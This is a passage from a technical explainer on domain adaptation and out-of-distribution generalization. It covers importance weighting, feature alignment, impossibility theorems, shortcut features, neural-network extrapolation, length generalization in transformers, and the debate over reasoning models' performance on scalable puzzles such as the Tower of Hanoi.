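If an input never occurs in the source domain, then Q(x) is zero and the weight is undefined. In the earlier example, source inputs were uniform on [0, 1] and target inputs on [0.5, 1.5]. Source inputs below 0.5 get a weight of 0 and those above 0.5 get a weight of 1, but there are no source examples to weight for target inputs above 1. The weights average 0.5 instead of 1, and the weighted error includes only mistakes on the half of the target that the source covers. The union of two intervals that was wrong on every target input above 1 has a weighted error of zero but a true target error of 50 percent.

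*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes such gaps as typical of modern problems with many features. The labels provide no direct information about inputs in these gaps, so the model's accuracy on them depends on how it extrapolates.

### Making the domains look alike

Developers use feature alignment to try to compensate for missing coverage. The model turns each input into a set of features, called a representation, and then classifies the features. A source input and a target input may have similar features even if they have nothing in common as raw data. A developer can therefore train the representation so that the source and target features follow nearly the same distribution, while training the classifier to be accurate on the labelled source data.

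A widely used method for this, the domain-adversarial neural network, adds a second classifier that learns to tell source features from target features, and trains the representation to make that classifier fail. This makes lowering the proxy A-distance a training goal. The method reduces two terms of the target error bound, the source error and the divergence, but does not address the joint error λ.

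*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which this omission ruins the result. Source inputs are uniform on [−1, 0] and labeled 1 above −0.5. Target inputs are uniform on [1, 2] and labeled 1 below 1.5. A rule that assigns 1 only between −0.5 and 1.5 is right on every input in both domains, so λ is zero.

Now suppose the representation adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are then uniform on [0, 1], so they are perfectly aligned. But source features are labeled 1 when they are above 0.5, while target features are labeled 1 when they are below it. Any prediction for a given feature value is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other, so a rule's source and target errors add up to 1. The rule that predicts 1 above 0.5 has a source error of 0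 and a target error of 1.

The bound still holds, because λ measured on the features has risen from 0 to 1. A representation that maps each target input x to 2 − x instead of x − 1 would have worked. Its target features are also uniform on [0, 1], but their label is 1 above 0.5, as in the source. The two representations have the same alignment and the same source error, so we cannot use unlabelled target data to tell which one works.

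Alignment created the problem in this example by turning covariate shift into concept shift. Before alignment, no input had different labels in the two domains. Afterwards, the same feature value has different correct labels depending on the domain. Zhao and colleagues prove an upper bound that shows this more directly by replacing λ with the average difference between the two domains' correct labels, taken over whichever domain gives the smaller value. In the example, this term is 0 before alignment if both domains use the common interval rule, and 1 after alignment.

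The bound also shows that before trusting an aligned model, a developer would have to know that inputs with similar features have similar labels across the domains. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* traces a related failure to the information a representation loses when it maps several inputs to the same features.

### When the classes have different frequencies

Alignment causes a second problem when spam is more common in one mailbox than in the other. Suppose the features are perfectly aligned and the filter flags 20 percent of the corporate mail. It then flags 20 percent of the private mail too, because it applies the same rule to the same distribution of features. If 60 percent of the private mail is spam, the filter misses spam amounting to at least 40 percent of all private mail, and its error rate is higher still if any of the messages it flags are legitimate.

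The same argument works for any flagging rate, so the source and target errors always add up to at least 40 percentage points, the difference between the two mailboxes' spam rates. For example, a filter that flags 40 percent of the mail has an error of at least 20 percent in each mailbox.

Zhao and colleagues prove a more general result, which also covers imperfect alignment. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Let A be this distance between the label frequencies of the two domains, and B the same distance between their features. If A is at least as large as B, then for any rule h applied to those features,

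S(h) + T(h) ≥ ½ (A − B)²

With spam at 20 and 60 percent and perfect alignment, this gives a minimum of 6.2 percentage points, much less than the 40 points from direct counting. The bound's advantage is that it shows how the minimum depends on alignment. Closer alignment lowers B and raises the minimum. The bound also holds when the two domains use separate representations.

The lower bound depends only on label frequencies, so it misses other failures. In the example with reversed labels, both domains have equally many inputs of each class, so the lower bound is zero, as Zhao and colleagues point out, even though the errors in the two domains add up to 1.

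They also tested a domain-adversarial network on three collections of digit images whose digit frequencies differ: MNIST, USPS and SVHN. In all four transfers they plotted, accuracy on the target rose within fewer than 10 training iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. They saw a similar pattern with artificially unbalanced data. These results fit the theory but don't prove that the label frequencies caused the decline, since the collections also differ in other ways. Whatever the cause, a developer would want to stop training at the peak, but finding it requires target labels.

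### Which assumptions are enough

A better method might avoid some of these failures, but not all of them. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) considers every possible method that uses labelled source data and unlabelled target data. It examines three assumptions: covariate shift, a small divergence between the source and target inputs, and a small λ.

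An assumption is sufficient, in their definition, if some method comes within any desired distance of the best target error in the class, with sample sizes that work for every pair of domains satisfying the assumption. Their results are:

| Assumptions | Sufficient? |
|---|---|
| Small divergence and small λ | Yes |
| Covariate shift and small divergence | No |
| Covariate shift and small λ | No |

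The positive result follows from the bound on target error and requires only ordinary training on the source. Assuming covariate shift as well doesn't strengthen the result, and it can't replace either of the two assumptions behind it.

The proofs of the two negative results both construct a pair of tasks that produce identical data for the developer but need opposite predictions on the target.

In an example of this with a small divergence, source inputs occur only at the odd thousandths in the range from 0 to 1, and target inputs only at the even ones, with equal probability at each point. If the class consists of thresholds, ½D is only 0.2 percentage points, for the same reason as in the earlier example with 100 strips.

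Suppose every source input has the label 0. In one version of the task every target input also has the label 0, and in the other every target input has the label 1. Both versions satisfy covariate shift, because no input occurs in both domains and so none changes its label. In both versions the developer gets the same data, which consists of odd points labelled 0 and even points without labels.

Any prediction for a target input is right in one version and wrong in the other, so a model's error rates in the two versions add up to 1. For every pair of samples, the model that the method produces therefore has an error of at least 50 percent in one of the versions. So in at least one version, the method produces a model with an error that high with a probability of at least one half. The class contains a perfect rule for either target, but the developer can't know which one to use, because no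 amount of data distinguishes the two versions.

In the version where the target labels are 1, λ is close to 1 because no threshold can assign alternating labels to neighbouring points. Requiring a small λ would rule this version out. The construction for a small λ needs domains that are far apart.

Suppose source inputs are uniform on [0, 1], with the label 0 between 0.85 and 0.95 and the label 1 elsewhere. All target inputs lie between 0.95 and 1. Each model in the class labels inputs below a cut as 1 and inputs above it as 0. Ordinary training picks the cut at 0.85, which has a source error of 5 percent. If we reweight the source so that only inputs above 0.95 count, training picks the cut at 1, which labels everything 1.

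| | If the target labels are 1 | If the target labels are 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint error λ | 10 points | 5 points |
| Target error after ordinary training | 100% | 0% |
| Target error after reweighting | 0% | 100% |

As described so far, the case with target labels of 0 involves concept shift, since source inputs above 0.95 have the label 1. Ben-David and colleagues remove the concept shift by alternating the points again, so that above 0.95, source inputs occur only at odd points of a fine grid and target inputs only at even ones. In both cases, covariate shift then holds, λ stays small, and the developer again has the same data.

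The reweighting here follows a proposal by Mansour and colleagues, because exact importance weights can't be used when the domains share no inputs. It chooses the weights that minimize the divergence between the weighted source sample and the target sample, which moves the weight to the source points above 0.95. Whether that helps depends entirely on target labels that the developer doesn't have, so reweighting can turn a perfect model into one that is always wrong.

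The theorem for a small divergence applies to any class with finite VC dimension if there are infinitely many possible inputs. The theorem for a small λ covers thresholds and many larger classes, including linear classifiers.

Both results concern the worst case. In real mail, similar messages rarely have opposite labels depending on which mailbox they came from, and Ben-David and colleagues note that adaptation clearly works in practice. The theorems show that covariate shift alone doesn't explain why. Another assumption must connect the labels in the two domains, such as that similar inputs usually have similar labels, and a developer needs reasons to believe it.

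### How many examples are needed when the domains overlap

The difficulty shown by the alternating points can remain even when the domains have inputs in common. Overlap makes importance weighting possible in principle, but a developer who doesn't know the weights has to learn from samples which inputs the domains share.

Suppose a domain has a million possible messages, half of them spam, and no pattern connects one message's label to another's. Every message is equally common in the corporate mailbox. The private mailbox contains either only the spam or only the legitimate messages, again all equally common. No weight exceeds 2, and the class needs only two rules, "flag everything" and "flag nothing", one of which makes no errors on the private mailbox.

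To choose between them, the developer needs a private message that also occurs in the labelled corporate sample. With 100 messages from each mailbox, the expected number of matches is 100 × 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.01, so the developer is almost always guessing. With about 1,700 from each, the chance of at least one match is 95 percent. If there are a hundred times as many possible messages, the samples must be ten times larger for the same chance.

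Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove that this kind of growth is unavoidable in general. Even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related, and even when a small class contains a perfect rule for the target, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. The number of possible long texts or images is enormous, so a guarantee needs strong prior knowledge about the task.

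Ben-David and Urner also prove that, in some settings, there are methods whose total sample size almost matches the minimum, and most of the examples can be unlabelled messages from the target. The labelled source sample then needs to be only about as large as in ordinary learning, where its size depends on the VC dimension of the class. They conclude that unlabelled target data provably help.

This is possible because, in the example with a million messages, the expected number of matches depends on the product of the two sample sizes, so 100 labelled corporate messages and 30,000 unlabelled private ones give about as many matches as 1,700 of each.

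A learner can also use unlabelled data to decide which source examples to ignore. Suppose again that source labels are 0 between 0.85 and 0.95 and 1 elsewhere, and that target inputs lie above 0.95. This time the source and target share their inputs above 0.95, and covariate shift holds there. Ordinary training still puts the threshold at 0.85 and misclassifies every target input. With the unlabelled target inputs, the learner can see that only the top 5 percent of the source range matters. About 500 of 10,000 source examples lie there, all labelled 1, and a threshold trained on them makes no mistakes on the target. This is safe under the assumptions that the labels stay the same and that the source covers the whole target, with weights no larger than 20.

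*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) studies the problem's difficulty without assuming the worst case. It assumes that each task, consisting of a source, a target and a correct labelling, is drawn at random from a probability distribution. In the mailbox example, suppose 99 percent of private mailboxes contain only legitimate messages. A developer who knows this can choose "flag nothing" without a single match and be right for 99 percent of them. Such prior knowledge can replace a lot of data, as long as the new mailbox is a random draw.

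### Relations that stay the same

Knowledge about causes can also connect the domains. Some of the features a model uses may change in their relation to the label, while others keep the same relation. A developer who knows which features are stable can train a model on those features with source data alone and use it on the target. Researchers call this causal invariance.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts skin cancer from two groups of causes and two groups of symptoms. The source and target populations have different skin tones, which changes how one group of symptoms appears. A model that uses only the causes still works in the target population. Adding the other group of symptoms may make the model more accurate, but only if those symptoms haven't also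 changed.

No amount of source data can show whether the relation between features and labels will hold in the target. With data from several source domains, the developer can check which relations stayed the same across them, but even those may change in the target. One established method, invariant causal prediction, keeps only the features that belong to every set with a stable relation to the label, and in practice it often keeps few or none.

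Using causal knowledge to restrict a model to stable features also has limits when there are no target labels. Kostin and colleagues note that ordinary training on source data frequently beats causal methods on realistic benchmarks. The developer often can't identify the stable features, and even when they can, those features may predict the label poorly.

Kostin and colleagues therefore study how much a few labelled target examples help. They consider linear regression, where a model predicts a number from d features, and measure how far its average squared error on the target exceeds that of the best linear model. Training on the target alone takes about d/ε labelled examples to reduce this excess to ε. With 50 features and an ε of 0.01, that is 5,000 examples, ignoring constant factors.

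Suppose instead that the developer can use causal knowledge to list k candidate feature sets, one of which yields an excellent model for the target. The developer trains a model for each set on plentiful source data and uses the target labels mainly to choose among the models. In favourable cases this takes about d labels, or 50 in the example, and the number doesn't grow as ε gets smaller.

The method splits the target labels into two halves. It uses one half to train a model on target data alone and discards every candidate that differs too much from that model. If no candidate remains, the method returns the target-only model, which protects the developer from a source model that would make predictions worse. Otherwise, it uses the other half to combine the remaining candidates into an average, discards those too far from the average, and repeats this until the list stops changing.

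The method can find the best candidate only if that candidate's target error is lower than the others' by a margin of at least about ln(k)/n, where k is the number of candidates and n is the number of target labels. For 8 candidates and 50 labels, this margin is about 0.04, ignoring constant factors. Choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the target sample may require a margin of about √(ln(k)/n), or 0.2 in this example. The guarantee also requires enough source data and a limited change in the input distribution.

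Kostin and colleagues prove that below the smaller margin, no algorithm can reliably match the better candidate, even with only two candidates and unlimited source data. If the margin is 0.01, choosing among 8 candidates takes about 200 labels instead of 50.

In linear causal models, large changes in the mechanisms behind the features produce large margins. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful after a large shift, when a bound based on the divergence may guarantee nothing.

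## What a network does with unfamiliar and more complex inputs

Training data cannot determine how a model behaves on inputs from regions where the source domain has no data. As in the earlier example with intervals, many rules can fit the source perfectly and still differ in the target, and the learning method's built-in biases determine which one the developer gets. In a neural network, these biases come from the architecture and from gradient descent, which adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to lower the training loss.

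### Shortcut features

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the source domain but not in the target domain. Suppose every legitimate message in the corporate mailbox carries the company's footer and no scam does. A filter that flags every message without the footer makes no mistakes there. In a private mailbox, no message has the footer, so the filter flags everything. If 80 percent of that mail is legitimate, the filter's error is 80 percent. A filter that uses the body text might do well in both mailboxes, so λ can be close to zero. But the footer filter already has zero error on the corporate mail, so training on that mail does not favor the filter that uses the body text.

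In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) produced a shortcut of this kind under controlled conditions. They trained small language models from scratch on puzzles about strings of letters. One operation, rotation, moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other, shift, moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. Each puzzle requires two operations in a row, and the model writes down the intermediate string before the answer, a practice called chain-of-thought reasoning.

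The models got every puzzle exactly right when the combination had appeared in training. In another run, the training puzzles covered every combination except two rotations, and the test puzzles asked for two rotations. The models got the intermediate string right every time, but the final answer in only 0.01 percent of cases. In those training puzzles, a shift always followed an initial rotation, so the rule "after a rotation, shift" fitted all of them. Zhao and colleagues report that the models followed the most similar combination from training. Given APPLE, a model that does this writes NCCYR, which is correct, and then shifts it to CCYRN, when a second rotation would give APPLE again.

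The same habit can also go unnoticed. When models trained only on "rotate, then shift" were tested on "shift, then rotate", all their intermediate strings were wrong but all their final answers were right, because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. A developer who checked only the answers would have concluded that the models could handle the new order.

In two further tests, which used one or two operations that had never occurred in training, the models got nothing exactly right. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model trained only on rotations has no information about what the symbol for a shift means, so no learning method could have passed. Exact matching also gives no credit for partial success. On an edit-distance score where 0 means a perfect copy, the models scored 0.13 on new combinations of familiar operations and 0.30 on entirely new operations.

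Zhao and colleagues continued training the models with data that included the unseen combinations. A share of about 0.015 percent, or 150 examples in a million, was enough for the models to generalise quickly to those combinations.

### Straight lines outside the data

When inputs fall outside the range of the training data, a model's accuracy depends on how it extends the pattern it has learned, as well as on which features it uses. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces, so the function eventually becomes a straight line in any direction.

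Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) show in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* how quickly a network's predictions approach a straight line outside the training range. Their theorem covers an idealised two-layer ReLU network with infinite width and infinitely small training steps. As the input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, the slope of the prediction approaches a constant, and at distance t the difference is of order 1/t. They also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range. The lines explained more than 99 percent of the variation in every case.

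Suppose a network learns x² from inputs between −1 and 1, and beyond 1 it continues in a straight line with slope 2, the slope of x² at 1. At x = 3 it predicts 5, while the correct value is 9. At x = 10 it predicts 19, while the correct value is 100. We can't detect this problem from the training error, which can be arbitrarily small because it only measures the fit between −1 and 1.

Xu and colleagues' networks failed in this way on quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. They did well on linear functions, but only if the training data extended in every direction from the origin. When one feature had the same value in all the training data, or when some features took only negative values, the error outside the training data was much larger. Xu and colleagues connect this to shortcuts. If camels appear only in deserts in the training images, some combinations of features are missing,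 and the network may extrapolate wrongly to a camel on grass.

A developer who knows the structure of the task can build its nonlinear part into the network. To find the shortest route to a town, for example, an algorithm repeatedly takes each neighbouring town's distance, adds the length of the connecting road, and keeps the smallest total. The addition is linear but taking the minimum is not. If the architecture computes the minimum, the trained parts only have to learn the addition, which they can extrapolate. Xu and colleagues used this idea for graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a network of points. With suitable designs, these models predicted well on graphs whose sizes, structures and road lengths had not occurred in training. However, finding the right design takes knowledge of the task or a long search through possible models.

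### Rules that depend on few features

In practice, models often stay accurate under changes for which no bound guarantees it. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) starts with the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs on photographs that all happen to have a red pixel in the top left corner. Nobody expects the network to fail on a photograph where that pixel is yellow, but the training data don't rule this out. A rule that labels cats and dogs correctly when the pixel is red, and swaps them when it is yellow, fits the training photographs perfectly and is wrong on every photograph with a yellow pixel.

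The normal rule and the swapping rule give the same output on every source input and different outputs on every target input. If the class contains both, the HΔH-divergence term, ½D, is 100 percentage points, and the bound guarantees nothing even though only one pixel has changed.

Aaronson and colleagues propose a preference for sparse rules, which depend on few of the available features. Suppose that there are n features, that the correct rule depends on at most k of them, and that the developer considers only rules with this property. Let d be the VC dimension of the class on any fixed choice of k features. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors,

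(d + k · ln n) / ε

training examples are then enough to guarantee, with high probability, that every rule in the class that fits the training data has a target error of at most ε. The condition is that the features used by the learned rule and by the correct rule have the same joint distribution in both domains. All other features may change in any way.

The term k · ln n reflects the added complexity of searching for the right features, and it is small. Linear rules over a million features have VC dimension 1,000,001. If each rule can use only five of those features, the paper's formula gives a dimension of at most about 715.

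The relevant features need not have exactly the same distribution, either. Let r be a number such that every sufficiently common event in the target, described in terms of those features, is at least r times as probable in the source. The developer then needs about 1/r times as many examples. If newsletters go from 10 to 40 percent of the mail, r is 0.25, so the filter needs about four times as much data. When no rule is perfect, the target error is at most

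(lowest source error in the class + λ) / r + ε

if the learned rule has the lowest possible training error. The number of examples now grows with 1/(r²ε²). The divergence D has disappeared from the bound, and r measures only how much the relevant features change.

This explains the pixel example, because the swapping rule uses an extra feature for no benefit. But it doesn't prevent a rule from relying on the company footer. A rule that uses only the footer is sparser than a good rule about the text, yet the theorem gives it no guarantee on private mail because the footer's frequency has changed. A developer would therefore still have to check which features the chosen rule uses.

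Networks also mix all their input features in the first layer, so a rule that is simple for the network may depend on every pixel. Aaronson and colleagues extend the theorem to rules that depend on a few directions in the feature space, each of which can combine many features. Some classes of these rules have infinite VC dimension, and the developer has to exclude them. The theorems show that sparse rules would generalise, but not that gradient descent finds them.

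### Inputs longer than any in training

Suppose the source (training) data contain only inputs up to a certain length and the target data contain only longer ones. No target input occurs in the source, so every source example gets an importance weight of zero, and reweighting leaves no examples to train on. The same is true if the target contains only proofs with more steps, or puzzles with more pieces, than any in the source.

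Bounds based on the distance between domains also fail. Zhao and colleagues' bound for chain-of-thought reasoning adds to the training error twice the largest change in how often any set of inputs occurs. For longer inputs that change is 100 percentage points, so the bound on the error is at least 200 percent. Its sampling term also assumes a rule fixed in advance, so it omits the error that choosing a rule by training can add.

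The HΔH-divergence can be smaller, but it reaches its maximum if the class contains two rules that agree on all short inputs and disagree on all long ones. A bound for longer inputs therefore needs a reason why the class contains no such pair, or why the learning method avoids the rule that is wrong on long inputs.

Suppose a model learns to add numbers of up to three digits, and its training set contains all one million pairs. At least three rules fit these data perfectly. The first is ordinary column addition, in which carries can travel any distance. The second works out the carry into each column from only the three columns to its right, which is enough for three-digit numbers because there are never more than three. The third is a table of the million answers, which has no entry for longer numbers.

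The three-column rule goes wrong when a carry has to pass through three columns whose digits each add up to 9. For 9,995 + 5 it gives 0 instead of 10,000. With random digits this happens rarely, so the rule's error grows slowly with length:

| Rule | 3 digits | 10 digits | 100 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column addition | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Carry from three columns | 0% | 0.3% | 4.3% | 36% |
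| Table of answers | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

More three-digit examples would not change anything, since the model has already seen them all. A test on ten-digit numbers would probably not reveal the three-column rule unless it contained several hundred sums.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) defines length generalization as the ability to process inputs of any length accurately after training on a finite sample of inputs of limited length. In the table, only column addition shows this ability. Sparsity, meaning how few input digits each output digit depends on, explains part of the difficulty. The last digit of a sum is easy to get right because it depends on only two input digits, however long the numbers are. The first digit can depend on all the input digits, including those in positions that were always empty in training.

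For arithmetic, the network's design seems to matter a great deal. Zhao and colleagues cite Cho and colleagues (2024), who found strong generalization only when the representation of each digit's position favored the right algorithm. This is the same remedy as building the minimum into a network for shortest routes.

### When transformers succeed on longer inputs

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, process text by attention, in which each position computes a weighted average over other positions. How well they handle inputs longer than those they were trained on varies from task to task. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* notes that scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a language model's loss falls with more parameters and data, don't predict this length generalization, and that model size and the number of examples often don't determine it.

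One explanation is the RASP-L conjecture, which says that a transformer will probably generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. RASP-L is a small programming language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do easily at any input length. The conjecture is a guess about training, supported by experiments. Huang and colleagues later proposed a formal framework in which they prove a result of this type for an idealized learner that picks the simplest transformer matching the short inputs.

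Guarantees of this kind hold only "in the limit", meaning that the learner will be right once the training inputs are long enough, but they give no figure for how long that is. A developer who has trained on inputs of length 50 can't tell from such a theorem whether 50 was enough. Several later works have tried to supply that figure.

*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) relates a transformer's output on a long input to its output on a shorter one. The argument relies on attention being an average. If 60 percent of the symbols in a text of 10,000 are A's, a text of 100 symbols with 60 A's gives nearly the same average. A transformer that gives the right output on the short text will then be nearly right on the long one, provided that the correct outputs for the two texts are close. In the proof, one part of the difference between the two outputs shrinks like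 n^(−1/3), where n sets the length of the shorter text, so halving that part requires the shorter text to be eight times as long. The argument helps little with tasks such as deciding whether the number of A's is even, because one extra A reverses the answer but changes the average by only 1/10,000.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves a stronger statement for transformers that store every number with a fixed number of bits. If two such transformers give the same output on every input up to length C, they give the same output on inputs of any length. The proof treats the two transformers as one combined machine with finitely many states and marks the states in which their outputs differ. C is at least the machine's height, which is roughly the length of the longest chain of different states it can pass through. If no input of length C or less leads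 to a marked state, longer inputs don't either.

So if the correct rule is itself such a transformer, and the learned model matches it on every input up to length C, the model is right at every length. This condition is hard to meet, because with ten possible symbols and C = 20, there are more than 10^20 inputs to match. Two transformers can also agree on nearly all short inputs and disagree on most long ones, so the lemma doesn't ensure that the divergence is small. The paper then gives bounds for finite samples, and according to its subtitle, a few long strings can be more useful than many short ones. For example, testing the three-column addition rule on all million three-digit sums would not reveal its error, but testing it on 9,995 + 5 would.

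### Chain-of-thought reasoning at other lengths and in other formats

Zhao and colleagues also varied the length of their letter puzzles, training models on strings of four letters and testing them on strings of two to six. The models did very well on four letters but failed to produce exact solutions for strings of three or five. They tended to add or leave out letters, giving answers as long as the training strings.

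The result for three letters is more informative because it rules out difficulty as the cause of failure. A three-letter string is simpler than a four-letter string and needs the same operations, so the models failed because the length was unfamiliar.

The number of steps in a puzzle had a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues varied the proportions of puzzles with different numbers of steps while keeping the training set the same size. Adding more one-step puzzles made the models better at one-step puzzles and worse at two-step ones. If the training set contained no puzzles with a given number of steps, the models failed on those puzzles.

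The tests of format inserted, deleted or replaced single symbols in the question. Insertions did the most damage. Changes to the letters or to the names of the operations mattered a lot, while changes to the other words mattered less. Part of this is expected, because changing a letter in the question changes its answer, and nothing in the input shows that the change was meant as noise.

The pattern was similar for models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. It also appeared when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two existing language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the same puzzles. They conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. That is a strong conclusion to draw from these models, most of which were trained only on two operations on letters. Commercial models are trained on many lengths, formats and kinds of task, so a new puzzle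 may be much closer to their training data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the companies can measure that distance, since the training data are secret.

### The dispute over puzzle complexity

The best-known test of large models on more complex inputs is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), from Apple. It tested reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's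 agent unless their own agent is present. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and then dropped to near zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. It came at four checkers of each colour, or 24 moves, in Checker Jumping and at three pairs, or 11 moves, in River Crossing. Close to the collapse, the models also began writing shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference.

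In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the language model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that the experiments measured something else. His clearest point is that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. The boat held three people, which makes the puzzle impossible with six or more pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues counted the models' failures on these puzzles as errors.

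Lawsen also argued that long move lists exceed models' output limits. At about 10 tokens (word fragments) per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows a full solution for up to 12 disks. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit cannot explain a collapse there, as Lawsen noticed. He suggested that models end their answers before reaching the limit, and pointed to outputs in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. When he asked for a program that solves 15 disks instead of a list of moves, several models were highly accurate. However, he ran too few trials to measure their accuracy reliably, and the recursive program for this puzzle is so well known that a model could have memorised it.

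In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They kept their main conclusion because accuracy collapses at smaller sizes. Their best evidence is how early the first wrong move occurs. It typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. A model running out of space or abbreviating its answer would not make an illegal move that early.

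Small random errors can't explain this either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If that means it succeeded 95 percent of the time, and every move was equally risky, the chance of an error was about 0.17 percent per move. At that rate, it would solve about two thirds of eight-disk puzzles, which take 255 moves, and its errors in the rest would be spread over the whole sequence. The model actually failed more often and earlier, so the risk per move must rise with the number of disks, even though the rules stay the same.

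Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running ten trials at each size. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves per request and started each new request from the position reached, which removes the problem of long outputs. The model still struggled from about eight disks upward. Two copies of the model working on the puzzle in dialogue did worse, and often moved the same disks back and forth endlessly.

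The results for River Crossing were very different once every puzzle had a solution. The model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take about 200 moves. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat for three. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can return, repeatedly, until everyone is across. Every actor stays with their own agent, so the solver doesn't have to search. With five pairs and a boat for three, most sequences of moves lead to a forbidden situation. The number of pieces is therefore a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

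### Unfamiliar inputs and hard problems

A model can fail on a complex input because it wasn't trained on similar data or because the problem is hard for that kind of model. In the first case, the hypothesis class contains a rule that does well on the target, and training on target examples can find it. In the second, even the best rule in the class, or the best that training can find in practice, has high target error, and more examples of the same kind won't help much. Anyone deciding whether to retrain a model needs to know which case applies.

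Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 31-move Tower of Hanoi puzzles but failed on 11-move River Crossing puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing was unfamiliar because larger examples are rare on the web. But examples with 100 pairs are presumably rarer still, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved those. Rarity therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the two results come from different models.

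*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) provides a more direct test by training small language models on Apple's four puzzles themselves. In Blocks World, the best model solved 97 percent of new puzzles similar to its training puzzles and 81 percent of puzzles from outside the training distribution, a loss of 16 percentage points from shift.

A change of domain can't have caused the failures on the other three puzzles, because the models were tested on the same kind of puzzle they were trained on. In the Tower of Hanoi, the model solved one of nine validation puzzles, the one with a single disk. In Checker Jumping, the models solved only puzzles that started in the goal position, and in River Crossing they solved none, despite a low training loss. Those puzzles were too hard for models of that size and design to learn from the examples provided.

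Larger and newer models do better, but they still have limits. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's. Every model's accuracy fell sharply at some puzzle size. GPT-5 Pro handled the largest puzzles before its accuracy fell, followed by Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

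Utsho and colleagues expect a model that follows an algorithm to get worse gradually, and take a sudden collapse as a sign of pattern matching. Their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi contradicts this. A model that follows the right algorithm and gets each move right with probability p solves the puzzle with probability p raised to the number of moves. For p = 0.999, this gives 77 percent at eight disks, 36 percent at ten and 2 percent at twelve. The fall is steep because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Separating the two explanations requires looking at where errors occur, as Shojaee and colleagues did.

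The closest comparable evidence for models from 2026 comes from a different task. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) ask a model to reconstruct a hidden formula one term at a time. Each term is 1 if a few particular input bits are all 1, and every example switches some terms on and others off. The label is 1 if an odd number of the switched-on terms equal 1. At depth g, the model receives the first g terms and a batch of labelled examples in which the next term is always switched on. It has to calculate what the known terms contribute to each label, remove it, and identify the bits that explain the rest. The number of examples it needs doesn't grow with depth, but the amount of calculation does.

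| Depth | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The formulas are random, so they are very unlikely to occur in the training data at any depth. The models therefore succeeded at depth 15 on formulas that were as new to them as those at depth 127. The models also receive all the correct earlier terms, so their own mistakes in previous steps can't cause them to fail. The difference between depths is the length of the prompt and of the calculation.

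When Koplow and colleagues let models write and run code, the collapse did not occur, and in one test the models got 44 of 50 steps right. The models could therefore describe the calculation, but could not carry it out reliably in text. It is still unclear whether training on longer calculations would help, because a calculation with a hundred terms may be both long and unlike anything in the training data. But a program that removes the known terms is the same for 15 terms as for 255, so a model that can write it does not have to generalize to longer calculations itself.

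## How much accuracy is lost in practice

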